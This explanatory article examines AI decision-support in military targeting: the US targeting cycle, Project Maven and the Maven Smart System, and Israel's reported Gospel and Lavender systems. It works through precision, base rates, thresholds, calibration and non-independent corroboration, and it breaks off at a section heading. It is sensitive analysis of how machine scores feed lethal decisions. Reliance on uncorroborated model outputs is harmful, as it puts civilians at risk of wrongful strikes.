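# AI decision support in military targeting: how operators weigh machine evidence against the risk of wrongful harm

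## How armed forces choose targets, and where AI enters

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a decision that a human then makes. Armed forces use such systems in targeting, the work of choosing what to attack and how. The software searches drone video, satellite images and other intelligence for possible targets, ranks them and suggests weapons. An operator, the analyst or targeting officer who reviews the output, decides what to pass on, and an authorised commander approves or rejects the attack. The United States, Israel, Ukraine and NATO all have such systems. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, US forces struck thousands of targets within days in the 2026 war with Iran, reportedly with help from Anthropic's language model Claude inside a platform called the Maven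 Smart System.

The commander remains responsible for the attack, but software may already have picked the candidate target (a person, object or place proposed for attack) out of a mass of data that no human has looked through. Civilians may die if people trust the model when it is wrong. If people ignore it when it is right, they may lose a real target or miss a warning that would have stopped a bad strike. Where these errors can enter depends on the routine a military staff uses to turn intelligence into an order to strike.

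### The targeting cycle

The US targeting process is unusually well documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets it out in six phases, is still the latest edition the public can read. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026 without publishing either text, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. The April revision has a new chapter that covers AI. Some details in the 2018 edition may be out of date.

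The Joint Chiefs define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. A camera can show a truck, but analysts have to infer its function, such as whether it carries rockets or vegetables, from other evidence. Much of the early work in the targeting cycle is making that inference.

In phase 1 the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, sets the objectives. The commander also issues guidance on priorities, the criteria for identifying targets, and who further down the chain of command may validate them. The process starts here because targets should follow from objectives. The Joint Chiefs caution against "simply servicing a list of targets". This warning matters more now that software can lengthen the list so easily.

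Phase 2 is target development. Analysts start with an enemy system and break it into parts. An air defence system, for example, divides into radar sites, missile sites, airfields and communications, and an airfield divides further into runways, fuel, munitions and personnel. For each part, the analysts ask how critical it is (how much the enemy would lose, how soon the enemy would feel the loss, how quickly it could be repaired) and how vulnerable it is. They keep their findings on each entity in an electronic target folder. As the folder fills, the entity moves from a list of nominations to the candidate target list, and from there to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if attacks on it are subject to conditions. A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other places that the law or the force's own rules protect.

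Vetting and validation are the steps between a candidate target and the approved list, and they are easy to confuse. In vetting, intelligence staff check whether the information behind the target is accurate. Vetting is optional, and commanders ask for it where they see a high risk of misidentifying something, or where a site may serve both civilians and the military. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, because that would overstretch the intelligence agencies and take attention from the risky cases. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander.

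In validation, a regular step, a board or similar body tests each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how a force may use its weapons. The board mostly considers whether the target, as described in its folder, is a proper one. If the folder wrongly lists a clinic as a command post, even a careful legal review can end in a strike on the clinic. Vetting is therefore the more important safeguard against a machine's misidentification, but it is in short supply. A tool that multiplies candidates would worsen the shortage unless commanders hold targets back until the agencies catch up. In a separate manual on target development, the Joint Chiefs concede that careless work can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions". Aftergood (2016) described the manual when it came to light, in *Joint Chiefs Urge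 “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*.

In Phase 3, specialists called weaponeers match weapons to targets. They work out which munition, and how much of it, would do the desired damage, given the target's size, shape and hardness and the angle and altitude of delivery. Trained staff then prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. Under the 2018 doctrine, no casualty figure alone determines whether a strike is approved, and commanders must refer targets with expected harm above a set threshold to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

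In phase 4, planners match targets with available forces and give the joint force commander a draft list in order of priority. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list, or delegates that decision. A single approval can therefore cover many targets, and the person giving it will usually see summaries of the evidence, backed by the target folders. Orders then go out to the units.

In phase 5, units plan the strike in detail, confirm that the target is still where the target folder places it and still worth attacking, and carry out the strike. Phase 6 is assessment. It produces an estimate of the damage, a judgment on how the munitions performed, an assessment of collateral damage and a recommendation on whether to attack again. This is the only phase in which a force can systematically discover that it misidentified a target, but most of the effort goes into determining whether the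 attack worked.

### Planned strikes and dynamic ones

Everything so far describes deliberate targeting, which deals with targets the staff knows about in advance. Some are attacked at a scheduled time. Others are "on call", meaning the attack is prepared but its time is not set.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter or a known commander whose location has just come in. The staff works through six quicker steps, called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect something (find). Operators establish what it is and exactly where, and must obtain positive identification at this step (fix). They keep it in view (track). They validate it, check restrictions, estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon, and the responsible commander decides whether to attack (target). Forces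 then carry out the attack (engage) and take a first look at the result (assess).

The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of diligence to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. They also note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may find and fix a target almost at once, after which approval can be much quicker. For some time-sensitive targets, the joint force commander may accept a higher risk to civilians, for instance to destroy weapons of mass destruction before the enemy uses them. In such cases AI has the most to offer through its speed, but operators also have the least time to find out that the software is wrong.

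### Who does what

Intelligence analysts collect and interpret the evidence and build the target folders. Targeting officers, whom the doctrine calls targeteers, connect that evidence to the commander's objectives, propose targets and recommend ways of striking them. The operations staff runs the attack. Civil-military specialists advise on civilians and protected sites. A legal adviser, called a staff judge advocate in the US military, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Only the commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the decision, can approve a strike.

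The law these people apply is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war. Three of its rules bear on almost every target:

- Distinction: forces may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce harm to civilians.
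- Proportionality: forces must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate.

Vetting and positive identification support the first two, and the collateral damage estimate informs the third. States interpret the law differently on how to treat a target whose status remains in doubt.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

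The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy, a research centre for humanitarian law and human rights, define AI decision-support systems as computerised tools that use AI software to help people make decisions in war. These tools display, synthesise or analyse data, and in some cases make recommendations or predictions. The definition covers both a program that tidies up a map and one that proposes whom to kill.

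An autonomous weapon is usually understood as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what the term means. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compares autonomous weapons with decision-support systems by their functions, their impact on the decision to use force, how much of the targeting cycle they cover, and their part in carrying out the decision. The last distinguishes them most clearly, since an autonomous weapon applies force, while a decision-support system gives its output to a person. Decision-support systems may, however, be used at many more points in the cycle, some long before anyone considers launching a weapon.

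*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, separates decision support systems that process intelligence from those that recommend targets, and both from AI inside weapons. Software that outlines vehicles in a video leaves the analyst to work out what the vehicles are for, but when software nominates one of them for attack, the analyst starts from the provisional answer implied by that nomination.

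On the US cycle, the uses of AI cluster in the middle:

| Step | What the software does | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Target development (phase 2); find, fix and track | Detects and tags objects in images and video; combines data from different sensors | Analysts confirm what the object is |
| Nomination and ranking (phase 2) | Proposes candidate targets and puts them in order | Operators accept, reject or reorder them |
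| Matching weapons (phase 3) | Recommends aircraft and munitions for each target | Planners choose among the options |
| Strike (phase 5) | Sends the target data to the weapon system | A human gives the decision that the software transmits |

There is much less public information about the use of AI to set objectives or assess strikes. Under the 2026 doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, AI may compare data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information", which could work as a safeguard. Whether this really corroborates the information would depend on how independent the sources are, because a second sensor adds little if a decoy can fool both in the same way.

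Commentators disagree about how much difference a human at the end of the process makes, and Israel is the main case. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the idea that such tools merely assist. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that the software has moved into identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can narrow or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. A defence of Israeli practice in the legal journal *JUSTICE* places AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase, followed by corroboration and review by legal advisers.

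The two accounts agree on the facts more than they seem to. Both place the software near the start of the process, since identification and nomination are early steps. They disagree about whether the later checks are independent of it. If reviewers go back to the raw intelligence, they have a fair chance of catching an early error. If they review a folder that the software helped to write, the *JUSTICE* article's sequence of safeguards offers much less protection. Standing procedures alone cannot show which kind of review takes place when the workload is heavy.

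### From Project Maven to a permanent program

The US effort began in April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, soon better known as Project Maven. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the team set out to train computer-vision models to detect and label objects in the footage. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images as training data. Google did some of the early AI work but chose not to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested, some by walking out. Palantir, a data-analysis firm, became the leading contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on a shared map where operators can manage targets.

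Maven became known for a figure from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recounts that a team of 20 using the system did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The figure measures labour and doesn't show how often the 20 were right. Some of the additional 1,980 people in 2003 presumably spent their time checking the work.

In May 2024, the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the system, worth up to $480 million, initially to serve five combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a particular function). A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

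On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg directed in a memorandum that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes the memo and reports comments from Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*, and an unnamed former senior defence official. Probasco said that formal training was missing because Maven had not been a program of record, the status that prompts the services to organise training and maintenance. Operators were therefore using it in real operations before that training existed. The official saw a large difference between a platform that comes up with targets for humans to review and one on which a force does its targeting outright, and thought the new status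 could, in theory, take Maven from the first to the second.

Other armed forces have gone the same way, some with their own software:

- Israel: the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates people as suspected militants. The report *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* examines both.
- Ukraine: Delta, a shared digital picture of the battlefield, combines reports from drones, satellites and troops.
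- NATO: the alliance bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, for the command that runs its military operations.

RUSI adds Britain, China and Russia to the countries whose militaries use AI to modernise targeting work.

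## From sensor data to a scored candidate target

Before software proposes a candidate target, it usually scores an object or a person and checks whether the score passes a cut-off. The steps behind the score and the mistakes that result differ a good deal between models that work on pictures and models that work on records about people.

### An object in an image

Long before a drone films a road, people have drawn a box around each vehicle in thousands of earlier images and given it a class label such as "truck" or "tank", much as Project Maven's labellers did. During training, the model produces its own boxes and labels for these images, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the output closer to what people marked.

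In use, the model proposes many possible boxes for each new frame. It gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for every class in its training data. One box might get 0.84 for "truck", 0.09 for "bus" and close to 0 for the rest. The software labels that box "truck" and attaches 0.84 as the confidence score, a measure of how strongly the model supports its output. It then deletes duplicate boxes around the same vehicle and drops every box that scores below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, the analyst sees this truck. A second truck, half hidden by trees and scored at 0.41, does not appear on the screen, and the analyst cannot know that it scored near the cut-off.

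The model may overlook a type of vehicle that was missing from its training images, or label it as whatever it most resembles, sometimes with a high score. Even a correct label describes only the vehicle's appearance and doesn't establish its function.

Software increasingly assembles the other evidence that analysts need to work out that function. *Stop Saying "AI"* describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Vision models detect and track vehicles, buildings and changes in terrain, language models extract names and places from text, and users set rules that trigger an alert when certain findings coincide. Such an alert can depend on several models, each with its own errors. Much of this description of the platform comes from Palantir's product page, and journalists tend to repeat the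 company's marketing, according to the paper.

### Buildings: the Gospel

Israel's Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, applies this sort of fusion to buildings and other structures. The fullest public description is in a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald. It draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymous. According to the Post, the Gospel takes in estimates from hundreds of predictive algorithms that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, built to search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks. Analysts can query the Gospel, and its output includes coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

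One of the image-recognition algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging when they buried a rocket. A former officer told the Post that the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. The presence of a rocket still has to be inferred from the fabric. If a farmer nearby had covered a field with the same material, the algorithm would identify the fabric correctly, but the field would be the wrong target.

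Human Rights Watch (2024), working from media reports, Israeli statements and interviews, lists the Gospel's other reported outputs as the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Better detection would not settle these cases, because whether anyone may lawfully attack such a building has little to do with how well the software located it.

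The published numbers for the Gospel count the targets it produces. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day. Neither the Post nor the military's own account gives an accuracy rate. In that account, last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) acknowledges that the Gospel makes suggestions. The system merges separate datasets and points the analyst to objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". The analyst must then examine the basis of the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result.

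### People: Lavender

The main account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI-generated targets. They say the system processes surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be an active militant.

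The model is trained on records labelled as belonging to people whom the military already regards as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learns which features set them apart. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who soon afterwards took command of Unit 8200, gives examples of features for a "target machine" of this type, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. The Post's sources also mention being named in Hamas files. The model then rates the rest of the population, giving high ratings to people with many of these features. Officers choose the cut-off above which a person becomes a candidate target.

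Human Rights Watch found a more technical description in a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and data science. It believes the tool he presented was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The tool uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers start with a set of suspected members and a much larger set of unlabeled people, a mixture of civilians and undiscovered members. The method suits this problem because a military rarely has a list of confirmed civilians, but without such a list it is hard to measure how often the model flags civilians.

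None of the features just mentioned makes anyone a lawful target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls them proxy features, as opposed to the facts that decide a person's legal status, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Proxies are common in war, and a uniform is a very good one when both sides wear theirs properly. When fighters don't wear uniforms, a model has to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's made-up example, a person with all ten features in a set has a 90% probability of being a member of an armed group. For someone with nine, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which feature is missing.

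The labels also limit what the model can do. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that the scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. When a model trained that way gives an ambulance dispatcher a high rating, it may be reproducing its labels accurately, and more computing power would not correct the error.

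### Reported use and the Israeli denial

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of Lavender's lists. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each and checked only whether the target was a man, often by listening to the voice. Permission to bomb then depended on an examination of collateral damage.

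The IDF rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, which had received the same officers' testimony, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. In the 2026 version of its longer statement, the IDF adds that being listed in the database cannot be the only reason for treating someone as a target, and that an analyst must always make the identification.

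Later Washington Post reporting supports parts of the magazine's account and complicates others. Three people familiar with the systems described Lavender's scores. The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. Before the war, a rule required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and two sources said the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

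Strong evidence contradicts the denial that Lavender scores people, including accounts from both outlets' sources and a lecture in which an Israeli officer spoke of ranking results and setting a threshold. Accounts of how thorough the review was differ mostly because the military cites its procedures while the officers describe what they did or saw, so both could be accurate. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own work, and the Post's range suggests that practice varied between units or over time. The magazine's sources also disagree on dates. One of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came after about two weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its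 systems to them.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

The 90% figure is easy to misread. A worked example with illustrative numbers, which do not describe Lavender, shows how large the error can be.

Among 100,000 adults, 3% belong to an armed group. This is the base rate, the share of real targets in the population before anyone considers any evidence. It gives 3,000 members and 97,000 others. A model catches 90% of the members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else:

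- Members flagged: 90% of 3,000 = 2,700
- Others flagged: 10% of 97,000 = 9,700
- Precision, the share of flagged people who are members: 2,700 ÷ (2,700 + 9,700) = about 22%

Nearly four in five of the people on the model's list are not members. Non-members outnumber members by more than 32 to one, so the 10% of non-members it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of members it correctly flags. Yet the developer could truthfully call the model 90% accurate, whether that means the share of members it flags, the share of non-members it clears, or the share of the whole population it classifies correctly. A model that flagged nobody would score 97% on that last measure.

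If "90% accurate" means 90% precision, the list contains the 2,700 members and only 300 non-members, instead of 9,700. To still catch 90% of members, the model would have to wrongly flag about 0.3% of non-members instead of 10%. If the developer meant one of the other measures, an officer who assumes "90%" means precision will believe that one in ten people on the list is there by mistake, when the true figure is closer to eight in ten.

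For Lavender, the reported check points to precision, because the staff sampled people whom the system had already selected. The reported totals also fit that reading. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of non-members, rating even half of Gaza's residents would have produced more than 100,000 false flags, far above the reported 37,000. The worst reading of the figure is therefore probably wrong, and critics would be mistaken to apply the 22% example directly to Lavender.

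At 90% precision, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people flagged in error, but that estimate is shaky. A random sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people, and this assumes that the sample was representative of the later lists. It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. The magazine describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the failures as people outside its military wing. Because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, a police officer might meet the first standard but not the second. Only the second comes close to the legal category that the IDF says it applies, which is membership of an organised armed group or direct participation in hostilities.

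Even careful writers can confuse these two error rates. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets that a system wrongly classifies as targets. A few pages later, the article uses the same term for the share of flagged people who are not targets, giving a rate of 1 in 100 for a group whose members have a 99% probability of being targets. In the illustrative population above, the first share is 10% and the second is 78%. Anyone who has to act on such a percentage should ask what numerator and denominator the developer used.

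### Moving the cut-off

The same model yields different lists depending on where officers set the cut-off. A higher one removes civilians from the list and lets more members escape. A lower one does the reverse. Continuing with the invented population, a model might perform like this at three settings:

| Cut-off | Members flagged | Members missed | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
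| High | 1,800 | 1,200 | 970 | 65% |
| Middle | 2,700 | 300 | 9,700 | 22% |
| Low | 2,850 | 150 | 19,400 | 13% |

The people added last are less likely to be members than the average for the whole list suggests. Going from the middle setting to the low one adds 9,850 people, of whom 150, or about 1.5%, are members. Lowering the cut-off to obtain more targets therefore adds mostly people with weak evidence against them.

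+972 Magazine reports such a change. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure from above to supply more. He also said that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that under a broader definition the machine began to include civil defence staff and police officers. A sample check made at one cut-off doesn't measure accuracy among the people added at a lower one. Unless staff repeated the check after each change, the 90% figure would have applied only to an earlier list.

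Wolf treats the choice of cut-off as a legal question, because the duty to take precautions in attack covers every feasible measure, and raising the cut-off could be one. On this view, commanders should quantify how many civilians a higher cut-off would spare and how many real targets it would miss. That is sensible, but it requires a measured error rate at each setting.

### Calibration

A score of 90 means a 90% chance that the person is a member only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the actual frequency. To test this, evaluators collect many cases with scores near 90, establish by other means whether each person is a member, and count the members. If about 90% are members, the model passes at that level, and the evaluators repeat the test at 80, 70 and so on. A model can pass without being useful, because one that gave everybody in the illustrative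 population a score of 3% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish members from non-members.

Many scores are better suited to ranking, since a rating of 90 may reliably mean "more suspicious than 80" without corresponding to any particular probability. The public accounts of Lavender do not settle whether its rating is a probability. The magazine's sources say the rating expresses how likely a person is to be a militant, and the Post calls it a percentage score. Wolf treats it as a probability in one place but suggests in another that 100 may have meant a full match with the set of features, which is not a probability. None of these accounts reports a calibration test.

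A model can also lose its calibration when it moves from its training data to the real population. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of members and non-members, and it is well calibrated on that data. Among people with a score of 90%, members outnumber others by nine to one. In a population where only 3% are members, the starting odds are 3 to 97 instead of even. Multiplying by nine gives 27 to 97, or about 22%, so the score now overstates the probability about fourfold. Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but in a war they have to estimate it, and the estimate depends on who counts as a member.

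### Unfamiliar terrain and changed behaviour

Models also fail when conditions differ from those in the training data. A vision model trained on vehicles in open desert may do badly in snow, smoke or streets full of rubble, or when the camera angle is new. The adversary can also change the conditions, and Hamas could switch to another fabric, for example. The score is not a dependable sign of these problems, because the model calculates it the same way whether or not the training data included relevant examples.

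With people, war changes the data. Sariel's examples included frequent changes of address and phone, which in peacetime may be unusual enough to carry some information. Human Rights Watch recounts that on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than one million people, to leave for the south. Civilians were then changing address because they had been told to. One of the magazine's sources said that people in Gaza also changed phones all the time during the war, losing them, swapping them and giving them to relatives. If the developers left the weights of these features unchanged, ratings would have risen for many civilians who had done nothing except flee. Neither outlet reports whether the developers adjusted the weights.

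Language causes similar problems. Two former senior military leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found that some systems for processing Arabic were inaccurate and missed important slang. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

### Several sources, one error

The usual remedy for a doubtful score is corroboration, which works very well when the second source is independent. Suppose a separate check, as accurate as the model in the illustrative example, is run on the 12,400 people on the list. It confirms 90% of the members, which is 2,430 people, and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, which is 970. Precision rises from 22% to about 71%. One more independent check of the same accuracy would raise it to nearly 96%.

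If the second source only repeats the first, it confirms all 12,400 and precision stays at 22%. The folder looks better because it has two sources, but the probability has not changed. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and the analyst needs to know how much the second source repeats the first.

A phone that has changed hands is the clearest example. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The calls, contacts, chat groups and location then all seem to describe the target, and they agree because they come from one device. A tracking tool officers called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when a marked person came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a phone-tracking tool to do this. If the tool tracks the same phone, its alert repeats the original mistake and adds an address.

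Face recognition can only partly break this chain. Soldiers obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and compared them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database, a source told the Post. The matches appeared to be accurate, so the method could catch when a brother was carrying the phone. Some soldiers still worried, because a match identified the man as the one in the database but didn't establish whether he was still an active member.

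Translation introduces errors earlier in the process. In the Associated Press investigation *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) report that Israeli intelligence uses Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate calls and messages, then cross-checks the results against the military's own targeting systems. An officer told them he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but listening to the original audio takes an extra step. If the same mistranslated sentence appears in both a person's profile and a keyword search, the cross-check compares the error with itself. The investigation, as quoted in the database AI for Less Suffering, also mentions a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic that was attached to several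 people's profiles. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students.

In defence of its tools, the IDF says that the Gospel and Lavender work from sources analysts have already gathered and assessed, and that they generate no intelligence an analyst could not otherwise reach. This counts against the idea that the tools invent targets. It also means that a high rating from Lavender cannot corroborate the reports that went into it, so an analyst who has an intercept and a rating derived from that intercept still has only one source.

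People can discount such repetition only if they can see it. According to the Post, analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and those from human sources. A former senior official doubted that even the person writing the report always knew which was which.

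## What the operator sees on the screen

US operators see much of their evidence through the Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it on 12 March 2026 at AIPCon, a conference run by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the demonstration. The most detailed public account of the interface is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on video demonstrations, news reports, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. Most of what the public knows about the screen therefore comes from people who sell or run the system, and a demonstration can leave out both safeguards and faults.

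### From yellow box to strike order

The main view is a map, which in Stanley's demonstration combined satellite imagery with other feeds, including a flight-tracking system, according to a Business Insider report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal.

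Stanley said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Stanley's testimony to Congress two months later, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), described analysts swivelling between eight disconnected screens. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Those figures are his rough impression, but they explain why operators wanted a single map so badly.

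Computer-vision models add their findings to the map. When a model detects a possible target in drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The yellow box marks only a detection, and a human is supposed to confirm or correct the label. CSIS describes that review as quick and straightforward.

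If the operator wants to pursue the detection, they can turn it into a candidate target with a few clicks. "Left click, right click, left click," Stanley told the audience. The candidate then goes onto a workflow board, where staff can follow it towards a decision. Neither Klare nor CSIS explains which stages the board contains. It may have separate stages for vetting, legal review and the collateral damage estimate, or staff may do some of that work elsewhere and record only the result. The review matters more than the number of clicks, since nominating a target in three clicks is harmless if someone then examines the evidence properly.

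Next, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike the candidate target. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In Klare's account of the demonstration, Maven also generates courses of action that specify the direction of attack and the munitions. The user selects an option, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same feeds.

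The choice of criteria affects which option ranks first. Suppose one aircraft can strike in six minutes but has fuel for only one pass, while another needs 15 minutes but could then circle for an hour. A ranking by time places the first aircraft higher. An operator who is unsure what the target is would do better with the second, because the operator could use it to watch the site before anyone had to decide. The three criteria CSIS names all concern how the strike is delivered. The real system may use others, such as the expected damage to nearby buildings.

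Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven* quotes Stanley calling it "revolutionary" that staff could find a target, plan the attack and order it without changing systems. He added that the process had once taken hours. His testimony also describes targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East falling from weeks to hours. He doesn't say when any of these periods start or end, so they can't be used to work out how long an operator spends looking at the evidence.

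Stanley told Congress that more than 50,000 people use the platform and that it gives everyone, from the forward operator to the President, the same view. A shared map helps when everybody needs to know that a unit has moved. It is less helpful when a label is wrong, because a senior officer who sees the same yellow box as the operator has not independently checked the operator's work.

Many of the new users are not targeting specialists. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that every Marine Corps command has been able to have accounts since October 2026, and that some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit. The Marines also file their routine situation reports through it. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army) describes work on a standard eight-hour operator course.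 Eight hours is not much time to learn how a vision model fails, though it is probably enough to learn the controls.

### What language models added

Computer vision draws boxes around objects in images. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let operators ask questions about the rest of the data in plain language. *A military chatbot can create battle plans* describes a fictional scenario that Palantir used to demonstrate the idea in 2023. An analyst receives an alert that enemy forces have crossed into friendly territory and types "Show me more details." The software displays satellite imagery, and an object-detection model finds a tank. The analyst has the chatbot send a drone, confirms the tank on video, and asks for three courses of action.

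By 2026 several of those planned features seem to be in use. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list Maven Threads, for analysing documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants equipped with an organisation's own information and tools. They also list Maven Logic, which lets staff build language-model functions without writing code. An operator may therefore be reading the output of a function that a colleague built recently, and the public accounts don't describe what testing it must pass first.

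Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time, and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Klare reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The models also helped prepare one-page reports for superiors, according to BBC sources quoted by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

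These outputs are harder to check than a yellow box, where an analyst can compare the word "truck" with the picture inside. To check a one-page summary of 200 intelligence reports, the analyst would have to read a fair number of them, which the summary was meant to avoid. A summary can also mislead by leaving out the one report that contradicts the others, even if every sentence in it is true.

Maven users cannot read all the text they process. In a June 2026 court statement, Stanley said that they process nearly two billion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model handles) a day on the top-secret network. He equated this with 1.5 billion words, or up to six million pages, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). At two minutes a page, reading six million pages would take 200,000 hours, a day's work for 25,000 people. The actual amount to read is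 smaller, because the same document may pass through a model many times.

An official at the geospatial agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of the tenfold increase from computer vision. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), citing Manson, reports a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. Tom's Hardware quotes the agency's director as saying that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. These figures are hard to reconcile, perhaps because a recommendation is not the same as a processed target. None of them measures how many of the targets or recommendations were correct.

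### Which models are in the system now

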